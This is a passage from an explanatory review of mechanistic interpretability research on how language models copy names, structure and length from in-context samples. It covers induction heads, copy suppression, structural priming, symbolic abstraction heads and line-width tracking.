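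For the sign-off, a researcher could combine this with the ablations from the dual-route study, using two samples that differ only in the name, one famous and one invented. Suppose removing token induction heads lost the invented name much more often than the famous one, while removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had little effect on either. The invented name must then have depended on token copying. If both names still appeared after the token induction heads were removed, the cause could be the concept route or token heads that the ranking had missed. The next test would be to remove the token and concept heads together.

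## What decides between copying a sample and following the request?

In the sample reply, "Marisa" follows "Hi", so a model that copied the sample here would have greeted Daniel by another customer's name. Most tests can't show whether a model relied on an example or on the request, because both usually lead to the same answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the example and the request lead to different answers.

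### A test with made-up words

Each prompt defines endings for four values, such as "small", "big", "one" and "many". It then shows three of the four possible combinations on made-up words:

| | one (-um) | many (-nak) |
|---|---|---|
| **small (-il)** | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| **big (-or)** | zud-or-um | not shown |

The prompt ends by asking for the "big many" form of a new word, "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the nearest example, "zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorized the answer in training.

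Once the answer has reached "wug-or-", an induction head would favour the copied ending "um", because "um" followed "-or-" earlier in "zud-or-um". But "nak" also appears in the prompt, so a copying head could supply the correct ending too if something directed its attention there. The test therefore measures which part of the prompt determines the answer, and a correct answer doesn't rule out copying.

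The preference for copying is

P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each complete form. If a model gave "wug-or-um" a probability of 6% and "wug-or-nak" 2%, P(copy) would be 0.75.

Of the 17 models tested, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70 and eight had one of at most 0.30. The other three fell in between. The table shows eight of the 17, with the share of prompts on which the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations, and what the models wrote when they answered freely:

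| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Wrote correct form | Wrote copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

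Size does not explain the split, since Pythia 12B copies and Qwen3 1.7B does not. Within the Qwen families, though, larger models copied less. P(copy) compares only two candidates, so a model can have a high score and still usually write something other than the copied form. Pythia 410M had the highest score but wrote the copied form in only 13% of cases, and in 56% it stopped after one ending.

### Which part of the prompt is in control

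Yang and colleagues tested what the answer depended on by blocking attention from the answer position to selected words without changing the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, the copied form was initially about eight times as probable as the correct one on average, but blocking attention to the "um" in the nearest example made the correct form about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, the correct form was initially about 7,000 times as probable as the copied one, but blocking attention to the word "many" in the request made the copied form 4.5 times as probable as the correct one. Blocking attention to unrelated lines changed little.

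In the Pythia models that mostly copied, the nearest ending had about twice the effect of the requested value. In the models that mostly answered correctly, the requested value had several times the effect of the nearest ending. Both parts of the prompt influenced both kinds of model, so the outcome seems to depend on their relative strength.

The request still affects the output of models that copy. In another experiment, the researchers used activation patching to replace the activity at the word naming the requested value with activity from a prompt that asked for the other value. When the new request called for a combination already in the prompt, the Pythia models wrote it in 59 to 69% of cases. When it called for the missing combination, they wrote it in at most 8% of cases, compared with 26 to 91% for the models that usually answered correctly. The Pythia models could use the request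 to select a form from the prompt, but they could rarely build a new one.

The same blocking test would work on the reply to Daniel, by blocking attention right after "Hi", first to "Marisa" in the sample and then to "Daniel" in the request. The made-up words are harder because the right answer combines two endings that never appear together, while "Daniel" can be copied from the request. But they are also easier because the prompt states what each ending means, while a sample output doesn't mark which of its words the new reply should keep.

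### Disabling the heads that favour the copy

Blocking attention to a word affects every head at once. To see whether a few heads were responsible, Yang and colleagues disabled the five heads in each model whose outputs most directly favoured the copied form. This raised the probability of the correct form relative to the copied one by a factor of two to seven in Pythia 1.4B, Qwen3 1.7B and several training stages of OLMo-2 7B, but made almost no difference in Qwen3 8B. Models that had given the copied form a higher probability than the correct one still did, and the five heads did not consistently account for even half the effect of blocking the words in any model. For the fully trained Pythia 1.4B, the effect clearly exceeded that of disabling random heads in only one of two cross-checks.

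Five heads may be too few. In a separate test on Pythia 2.8B, the researchers took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores and replaced their outputs at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. When the researchers supplied the correct answer up to its last ending, this change raised the model's accuracy on that ending from 18% to 49%. That is no better than guessing at random between "nak" and "um", so the model may have become less likely to copy without becoming better at finding the right ending. When the model had to write the whole missing form, its accuracy rose from 5% to 11%. Its accuracy at writing combinations that the prompt had shown fell from 81% to 56%.

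Other experiments also suggest that copying is spread over more heads than researchers usually disable, so an output can be copied even when no small group of heads accounts for it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that models got from repeated text, with the smallest losses in two of the larger GPT-2 models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), disabling six heads in Pythia 410M cut the model's accuracy at continuing repeated text by 43%, and disabling all 11 heads that were selective for induction reduced it to zero. The intact model was right only 3.7% of the time, however, so this result is weak evidence about models that copy well.

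Models can also learn to copy without the attention pattern typical of induction heads. Şahin and colleagues, whose HAPAX method removes the reward for copying, also tried penalising that pattern. Their models learned to copy anyway, by reading the information from neighbouring positions.

Yang and colleagues tried a more specific penalty while training SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on another billion tokens. They penalised the ten heads that most favoured the copied form for attending to the nearest ending, and those heads' attention to it fell from about 0.3 to below 0.01. The model still gave the copied form slightly more probability than the correct one and never wrote the correct form, so weakening the copying route did not teach it to build the answer.

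### Heads that copy wrong labels

Researchers had already linked particular attention heads to harmful copying. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels. In one artificial task, every vegetable in a prompt might be labelled "sport". On 14 ordinary datasets, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones. Predictions read from the model's middle layers were better than its final predictions, and switching off all the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6%.

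They traced part of the problem to what they call false induction heads, which have three properties:

- They attend to the labels in earlier examples.
- They attend mainly to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new one. For "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic".
- They raise the probability of the labels they attend to.

Disabling five of these heads in GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only the artificial task, so the heads' role was not specific to one dataset. The rest of the gap may have remained because the researchers missed some of the heads involved, or because setting the heads' outputs to zero harmed the model in other ways.

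Liu (2026) argues in *In-Context Fixation* that copying a single label can't explain this kind of error. When eight examples of a dog-or-cat task had a mix of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to the nonsense labels and less than 0.2% to "dog", the right answer. This rules out an attention head that copies one particular label, but not one that attends to all the earlier labels. In Pythia-1B, disabling the heads that most favoured the wrong label did not restore the right answer, and it reduced accuracy with balanced examples.

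An example can also mislead a model about which rule to apply. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether models could infer an arithmetic operation from up to eight examples, one of which used the wrong operation. Across this task and one with invented vocabulary, a single wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. When it changed a right answer from Qwen3-4B to a wrong one, the new answer followed the wrong operation in 81% of cases. Such an answer need not appear anywhere in the prompt, so token-level copying is a poor explanation. Disabling five to ten selected attention heads improved accuracy by up to a relative 11% in one model, but by no more than about 2% in Qwen3-4B.

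Some attention heads seem to pass on a rule from the examples, much as induction heads pass on a token. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3". With 16 examples, the model continued the pattern in 86% of cases. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with outputs from ordinary sums, the model went back to correct arithmetic every time. These heads attended to earlier answers, as induction heads would, but together they added the "+1" to the new sum. A head can therefore attend to an example without copying a token from it, as concept induction heads also do when they carry a word's meaning.

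### A head that works against copying

Models also have attention heads that reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. In response, the head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

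The mechanism depends on whether a predicted token is already in the context, regardless of whether copying it would be a mistake. Such a head could therefore make "Tully" less likely in the sign-off as well as "Marisa" in the greeting. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that heads that seem to favour the truth by suppressing a false statement in the prompt would also suppress a true one.

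Copy suppression also partly explains why models compensate when researchers disable a copying head, since the suppressing heads then have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues disabled the main heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to supply a name, and found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. They found weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models but did not establish how it works there.

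In Pythia, suppression develops after copying. *Copying Before Suppression* tracks how the models learn to choose a name that appears once in a sentence over one that appears twice. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly 32% of the time, worse than chance, because several attention heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppressed the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention at that stage, compared with 93% at the end of training. Putting the mature head's parameters into early versions of three models was enough on its own to produce 35 to 68% of the improvement from full training.

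### The request gains control before the answer is right

On the made-up words, copying also came first. Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training:

| What the model could do | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Repeat the new word | 11 billion |
| Write combinations shown in the prompt, half the time | 224 billion |
| Give each single ending correctly, at least 70% of the time | 338 billion |
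| Depend more on the request than on the nearest ending | between 336 and 630 billion |
| Rank the missing form first more often than chance (25%) | about 1.5 trillion |
| Write the missing form, at least 15% of the time | about 3.6 trillion |

On a fresh set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at about 1.8 trillion training tokens, still long after the request had become the stronger influence. A model can thus keep giving the copied answer for hundreds of billions of tokens after that change. The copying heads also remained active after the change. Disabling them had as large an effect at about a trillion tokens as at 168 billion.

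The Pythia models may copy partly because they trained on only about 300 billion tokens. More training does not always stop the copying, since OLMoE, a related model, still copied after 5 trillion tokens. The request also does not always gain control before accuracy rises. In all seven training runs that ended above chance, the request first gained control at or before the checkpoint where accuracy passed chance, but in one older OLMo run control then wavered until after accuracy had risen. In OLMo-2 7B, the two changes happened at about the same time when a version of the test used short codes instead of word endings.

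### What further training changed

Yang and colleagues produced the change much faster by training on suitable examples. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2 on another billion tokens, 3% of which came from artificial documents that defined endings and then asked for combinations. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to below 0.01, with most of the fall in the first 50 million tokens. The model had almost never written the missing form before this training, and afterward it wrote it in 99% of cases. Ordinary text had no such effect, even when the researchers selected passages that define a term and later use it.

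In the 360-million-parameter version, the documents worked about as well when every combination they asked for had already appeared on another word. Practice in answering from temporary definitions was therefore enough, even without practice on missing combinations.

The benefit was narrow, as none of five other tests of combining rules changed by more than 3 percentage points in the larger model. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned that model on exercises in which a passage defined a label or rule and a question depended on it. Its accuracy on classification tasks with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third, but it did not improve on the made-up words, which required combining endings from the prompt. A model that reliably replaces "Marisa" with "Daniel" could therefore still follow the sample when the request calls for a new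 combination, such as a refund and a replacement in the same reply.

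## How is the structure of a sample reproduced?

A reply can replace every name and fact in a sample and still keep its structure. Structure covers at least three kinds of resemblance, and token-level copying predicts something different for each:

| Kind of structure | Example | What copying predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Literal markers | Headings, brackets, bullet signs | The output has the same marks, and they change when the sample's marks change |
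| Sentence patterns | "sent the customer a refund" instead of "sent a refund to the customer" | The pattern carries over only through shared words, such as "to" |
| Abstract arrangements | "Same, different, same", whatever the items are | Old items come back, but new items don't fall into the old arrangement |

### Literal markers

Formatting markers are tokens, so a model can copy them like any other token. In a sample with a bulleted list, a bullet sign follows each line break. When the model finishes a line of its own list, an induction head matches the line break to earlier ones in the sample and makes the same bullet sign more likely. This copying preserves arbitrary choices, such as asterisks instead of hyphens.

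Numbered lists are harder to copy. If the sample has three items and the reply needs a fourth, "4" may not appear anywhere in the prompt. In that case a copying head can't favour "4" over "5", so the model has to continue the count. Line width has no token to copy, because it depends on how long each line is.

A matching marker can come from a task-level representation as well as from copying. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models and three kinds of prompt: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In the multiple-choice prompts, the answer to each example was a letter in brackets, such as "(d)".

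The function vectors encoded more than the relation. Vectors for the same relation, such as antonymy, were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions, whereas vectors that encoded only the relation would point in much the same direction for all three kinds of prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors clustered by question format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a cluster (1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal).

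The researchers then added these vectors to the model's state on a prompt with two competing tasks. It gave three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and ended with a new English word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% of its probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector changed the probabilities as follows:

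| Source of the vector | Largest increases with a function vector | Largest increase with a concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", 31 points, and "dou", 27 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. The function vectors therefore carried the language or layout of their source prompts as well as the relation. These figures come from a single prompt, but the language effect also appeared across relations. Function vectors from French prompts made French answers substantially more likely in the two larger models, but barely more likely in the two smaller ones.

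The steered prompt was not a multiple-choice question, so it was the added vector that made the bracket more likely. A bracket that matches the sample's therefore doesn't prove that a copying head produced it.

The vector might still contain a copied bracket, because every multiple-choice prompt has brackets and averaging would not dilute them. Opiełka and colleagues print an example prompt that ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. Yet the vector raised the probability of "A" by only 1 point. It may partly represent a bracket the model has just processed, rather than one it is about to produce.

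The concept vectors in the table come from a different set of heads. To find them, the researchers compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts and calculated

concept score = rank correlation between (similarity of the two outputs) and (1 if the prompts show the same relation, 0 if not).

A head scores highly if its outputs are similar for questions about the same relation, even when the question format differs. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads by this score included none of the top 20 for function vectors, and the two top-50 lists shared one head. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top-50 lists shared 12.

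Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors but less able to make the model perform a task. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and activation patching did not identify the heads they come from as causes of the right answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads act on it, or that they may be a backup. In either case, the heads that most clearly influence the answer mix the task with its format.

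An unusual bullet marker could help distinguish copying from a general representation of "bulleted list". If a sample uses "~>", copying would preserve it, while the general representation would probably favour a common marker such as a hyphen.

### Sentence patterns

Structural priming is the tendency to reuse a grammatical form without reusing its words. Psychologists first studied it in people, often with English sentences about giving or sending. Such sentences can take the prepositional form ("The guest threw the pot to the lady") or the double-object form ("The guest threw the lady the pot"). People who have just read one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence.

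Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 and related models for the same tendency. They measured

priming effect = log P(target | earlier sentence in the same form) − log P(target | earlier sentence in the other form).

The two earlier sentences have the same content, so the comparison isolates the effect of their form. An effect of 0.7 means the matching form makes the target about twice as likely.

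In the strictest test, the earlier sentence shared no words with the target, not even "a" or "to". For example, the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" followed either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", which has the same prepositional form, or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie", which has the double-object form. The second-largest GPT-2 model gave the target a higher probability after the matching form in 65% of cases for prepositional targets and 72% for double-object targets, where chance is 50%. A pure copying head cannot raise the probability of any word in these targets, because none appears in the earlier sentence, so something other than token-level copying must reproduce part of the form.

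This structural part was fragile. When the earlier sentence was nonsense, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect disappeared for the prepositional form but partly remained for the double-object form. It also fell sharply for both forms when other short sentences separated the earlier sentence from the target. Each additional sentence in the same form, up to five, made the target more probable.

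Shared words also strengthened the effect. Repeating the verb helped more than repeating all the nouns, and repeating small words such as "the" and "to" also helped considerably. Sinclair and colleagues could not tell whether the shared words reinforced the model's representation of the form or had a separate influence.

In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) calculated the priming effect for each token of the target sentence. These effects add up to the effect for the whole sentence, so the researchers could see where the shared words made a difference. They tested GPT-2 and several models with 7 billion parameters.

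When the two sentences shared nouns, the boost appeared only at the repeated nouns, as expected from copying. A shared verb also made the later nouns more predictable, even though they were new. After an earlier double-object sentence with "gave", for example, the models predicted that a word for a person would follow "gave the". Copying a noun from the earlier sentence could not explain this, but a representation of how "gave" arranges its objects could.

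The part of priming that comes from individual words is clearest when sentences share nouns, while a shared verb seems to connect the words to the sentence structure. Shared prepositions and determiners were also among the strongest predictors of priming in a statistical model fitted to 30,000 pairs of sentences. People show no such dependence on these small words with this kind of sentence. A language model that reuses a sample's "to" may therefore reuse the pattern around it partly because of that one token.

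Sentences to which the models assigned a lower probability had a stronger priming effect, as surprising sentences do in people. This is further evidence against simple repetition, because a pure copying head adds the same amount to a token's logit however surprising the sentence was. But the models were less consistent than people. Without shared words, only 26 to 38% of the sentence pairs showed a positive effect for both forms. In many of the others, the models favoured the same form regardless of which one came before.

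These experiments measured the probability of sentences that researchers had written. Later work examined what models write themselves. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT and Vicuna, two chat models, tended to complete a sentence in the form they had just read. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, ran a larger test on seven models without instruction training. The models read one sentence and then completed another that began, for example, "The student sent the". Averaged over the models, the completions had these forms:

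| Sentence before the opening | Prepositional form | Double-object form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Neither form | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| The other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| The same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| The same form, with a person from it as the new subject | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Much of the increase in the prepositional form came from reading any sentence about a transfer. Even a double-object sentence more than doubled the prepositional form's frequency, perhaps because it suggested a recipient. A prepositional sentence added only another 7 percentage points. The double-object form became more than twice as common when the new sentence was about a person from the earlier one, so continuity of words or topic strengthened the pattern here too.

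Completions in the matching form also repeated more words from the earlier sentence. The researchers don't know whether repeating the words leads the model to repeat the form, or the reverse. Some completions kept the form but changed the preposition. For example, after "The prince saved the computer for the secretary", the model Phi-2 wrote "A professor gave a paper to a student".

The size of these effects is uncertain because a trained classifier labelled the completions. It agreed with human labels in 86 to 90% of cases, but for one model, only half of the completions it labelled as prepositional were prepositional. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample, the effect of an unrelated sentence was in the same direction but mostly not statistically reliable.

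In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) measured structure more broadly by breaking dialogue down into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". All 16 Llama and Gemma models reused more rules from the turn they were answering than from an unrelated turn, with odds 2.0 to 4.3 times as high. Instruction-tuned models reused 19 to 26% of the previous turn's rules, compared with 14 to 17% for their untuned versions. But the tuned models' replies also contained more rules, which gave them more chances to match. Among replies with the same number of rules, tuning lowered the odds of reusing a given rule by about 40%. People mostly use tuned models, and a sample's sentence patterns may influence these models less than the experiments on untuned models suggest. However, Eberstadt could not separate the effect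 of grammar from that of topic, because a reply usually shares its topic with the previous turn.

All of these studies measured probabilities or finished text, so they don't show which heads carry a sentence pattern. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) went further by extracting steering vectors from context sentences, altering what the vectors encoded about the form a verb usually takes, and measuring how the model's preference between forms changed. This tests whether that information can influence the choice, but a vector extracted from a whole sentence doesn't identify the heads that normally supply the information.

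### Abstract arrangements

An arrangement such as "same, different, same" has no words of its own. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues one. Their prompts have this form, though they used random tokens:

> cup^lamp^cup
> sky^rope^sky
> fern^coin^

The answer is "fern" because the third item repeats the first, a rule called ABA. Under the ABB rule, the third item repeats the second, so the answer would be "coin". After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

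An ordinary induction head would promote every word in the prompt except the correct one here. It would match the current token, the "^" after "coin", to the earlier uses of "^", which come before "lamp", "cup", "rope", "sky" and "coin".

The researchers found evidence for a mechanism with three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. At the second "cup", they attend to the first "cup" and pass on mainly its position, which marks the item as a repeat of the first.
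2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each example. They predict the role of the next item, in this case "repeat of the first", instead of a particular word.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads look for the item with that role in the unfinished example. They find "fern" and raise its logit.

The last stage is a form of copying, since the retrieval heads read "fern" from the prompt, but the earlier stages determine where they read. The right answer depends on both an abstract representation and a copied token.

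To test whether the heads in the first two stages carry a role or a word, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer. In the example, the ABA prompt ends with "fern^coin^". A matching ABB prompt would contain "lamp^cup^cup" and end with "coin^fern^", so its answer is also "fern". If a head carried the word, moving its output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt would change nothing. If it carried the role "repeat of the second", the move would shift the model towards "coin", which is wrong for both prompts. The researchers found heads that caused this shift at the expected positions and layers.

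They also ablated the heads of each kind, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. They used only 20 prompts for each rule or test in both the patching and the ablation, but the difference was large.

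Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads. Heads' symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with their induction scores, but 0.82 with their function-vector scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. Part of that agreement comes from the method, because both scores measure how much patching a head at the end of the prompt changes the answer to ABA and ABB problems, while the induction score measures attention in repeated random text. Still, the low correlation shows that a head's ability to continue a literal sequence is a poor predictor of its role in continuing an abstract one.

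The roles were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also kept some information about the particular words. This fits the finding that function vectors mix a relation with the format of its examples. The ABA experiment kept the format constant, so it couldn't show whether the roles would stay the same in a different format.

Two later studies found related mechanisms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that a model the researchers trained developed three candidate symbol abstraction heads with the same pattern of attention. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), about twenty heads in Qwen3-4B store the class of each example sentence at its label. Other heads then look up the label by class, much as an induction head looks up a continuation by word.

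Ordinary induction heads can still help reproduce some kinds of structure. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to predict artificial sequences with a hierarchical structure. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. These heads may be enough when the items themselves recur in the sequence, but the last ABA example consists entirely of new items.

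*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports mixed results. Removing three induction heads improved performance on some simple pattern tasks, but on another measure, removing induction heads lowered performance about as much as removing neurons associated with repetition. The researchers suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate these neurons, which would mean the heads help reproduce structure in ways other than promoting the next token.

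### The structure of the customer service reply

In the reply to Daniel, copied markers such as "Hi" and "All the best" could account for some of the order of the parts. The source of the sentence pattern is less clear. The sentence about the charger has roughly the same pattern as the sample's sentence about the refund (a subject, a verb and "on" with a day). But the pattern may come from the worker's request, which said that a replacement leaves the warehouse on Friday and is even closer to the model's sentence. To find out, a researcher could change the sample to "On Tuesday, the refund for your March order went out" and count how many more replies begin their news with "On Friday". Some of the increase could still come from copying "On", so a stronger test would use a sample that puts the time first without that word, such as "Yesterday, the refund for your March order went out".

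The order of greeting, thanks, news and sign-off is abstract but conventional, so a model would often choose it without a sample. A better test would use a Spanish sample that puts the news before the thanks. An English reply in the same unusual order would share few tokens with the sample apart from names and punctuation, so token-level copying could hardly explain the order. The model might instead be following a representation of the parts and their order.

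The email would have a "same, different, same" arrangement if the sample ended with "Thanks again, Marisa", so that her name appeared at both the start and the end. After "Thanks again," an induction head would promote "Marisa". If the model wrote "Daniel" instead, it would have kept the relation between the two positions but used the new name, as the retrieval heads do with "fern". Blocking attention from that point to "Daniel" in the greeting would show whether the model takes the name from the greeting or from the request.

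### Structure across a full document

None of these experiments tested a full document. Pucci and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each completion, and Eberstadt analysed replies of at most 40 tokens. The experiments on ABA rules and question formats scored a single answer. All of these experiments therefore leave open whether a model would follow the order of sections in a sample report, or a pattern that recurs within each section.

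The sample's influence on structure could weaken over a long document. Priming between sentences faded quickly, as did the effect of a single injected vector. But the model can attend to the sample as it writes, and headings give it fixed points to continue from.

The model can also take structure from the text it has already written. Suppose every section of a sample report states a finding, gives an example and then restates the finding. Once the model has written two sections this way, they serve as further examples of the arrangement, and they are closer in the context than the sample and on the right topic. To test whether the model can use them, a researcher could remove all headings from the sample, let the model write two sections on a new subject, and then block its attention to the sample. If the third section still restated its finding at the end, that would show the model can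 continue the arrangement from its own text.

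## How is the length of a sample reproduced?

The sample reply to Marisa has 21 words, but the number 21 doesn't appear in it, so a copying head has no count to copy. It can only copy a marker for where a text ends, such as the end token a model produces when its output is complete. The head also needs a matching context to put that marker in the right place.

If the end token or some other marker follows the sign-off "Oren Tully" in the prompt, a copying head can promote the same marker once the model has written "Oren Tully" in its reply. This can end the reply without any part of the model having to measure its length.

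A product description of ten sentences usually has no such sign-off. Suppose a copying head matches full stops, and only one of the sample's ten comes before the marker. If the head gave the marker a 10% chance after every full stop, the model's descriptions would average ten sentences, like the sample. But 27% of them would end within three sentences, and only 20% would have between eight and twelve. Copying could therefore get the average length right but miss the length of most individual outputs. To match the sample's length reliably, the model needs some measure of how much it has written or how much is left.

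Even a network that only copies needs such a measure if it has to stop at a set point. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained small recurrent networks to write out a sequence a given number of times and then produce an end token. These networks carry an internal state from one token to the next. In one type, the state came to represent how much was left to write, whatever the total. Changing this representation made the network stop one copy early, with the rest of the output correct, in 94.4% of new sequences. Transformers work differently, so they may not stop in the same way.

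Training with an end token may encourage a model to count. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which Newman and colleagues trained a model of nested brackets without an end token. The model could handle sequences up to ten times as long as those in its training data. The researchers attributed this to the absence of an implicit counter, which develops when the training data includes the end token.

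### When a copied marker is enough

A model can reproduce the length of very short outputs without counting tokens. For example, a prompt might contain lines such as "apple → red" and "lime → green", and the model has just written "yellow" after "corn →". "Yellow" has not appeared before, so a head that matches only the current token finds no match. A head that can also match the previous token finds the arrow in each earlier line, where a line break came two tokens later, so it can promote a line break after "yellow". The task is even easier with a fixed set of labels, because a label such as "positive" may already have a line break after it in the examples.

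Copying an end marker works only near a distinctive token, such as the arrow. A head that matches the last three tokens can place the marker up to three tokens after the arrow, but it can't distinguish the 40th token from the 50th. Copied markers could therefore explain why a model gives a one-word answer after one-word examples, or fills a table cell with a single number. They poorly explain why a summary or an email matches its sample in length, unless the text has a recognisable ending.

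### How closely outputs follow the length of samples

Models do follow the length of samples in texts longer than a few words. Juseon-Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization*, asked two models to shorten sentences from news articles, which had an average of about 24 words. They put eight examples in the prompt and varied the length of the example summaries:

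| Length of example summaries | Average output, Llama-2-13B | Average output, GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 6.4 words | 6.8 words |
| 10 words | 9.6 words | 10.6 words |
| 15 words | 12.5 words | 14.0 words |
| 20 words | 14.8 words | 16.3 words |

Making the examples four times as long made the outputs only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. The task probably explains part of the shortfall at 20 words, since many of the original sentences were hardly longer than that.

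Short samples can also make outputs too short. In a second test, Llama-2-13B shortened sentences from two collections whose reference summaries keep 76% and 72% of the original length. When the examples came from a collection with similarly long summaries, the model's summaries fell short of the references by 4.5 and 6.2 percentage points. When the examples came from a collection whose summaries keep only 45%, the shortfall grew to 22.8 and 27.1 points. The two sets of examples differed in style as well as length, so length may not explain the whole change. *GRAD* (2025) also reports more concise answers after short, focused examples, but these differed in content from the longer ones too.

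### How a model infers the width of a line

These experiments did not examine the models' internals. The most detailed account of a model matching a length concerns text with a fixed line width, such as archived emails and scanned court rulings. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They added line breaks to unbroken prose so that no line exceeded a set width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks in the right places, although the width was not stated in the text and the model receives tokens instead of individual characters.

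In one example with a limit of 50 characters per line, the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model starts a new line. When the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word, "tin", would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line.

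The model makes this decision in four steps:

1. **Count the characters so far.** Attention heads in the first two layers attend to the last line break and the tokens after it. They estimate the count from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and adjust it for unusually long or short tokens.
2. **Measure the width.** At each line break, a similar process counts the characters since the previous break.
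3. **Compare the two.** Other heads, called boundary heads, attend to an earlier line break when the current count is slightly below the width measured there. Several of them respond at different distances from the limit, and their combined output gives the number of characters left.
4. **Check the next word.** Later layers combine this number with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a line break and lower that of the word.

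The model represents the character count as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct without the enormous range that a straight line would need. The curve also makes the comparison in step 3 possible, because a boundary head can rotate it until each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

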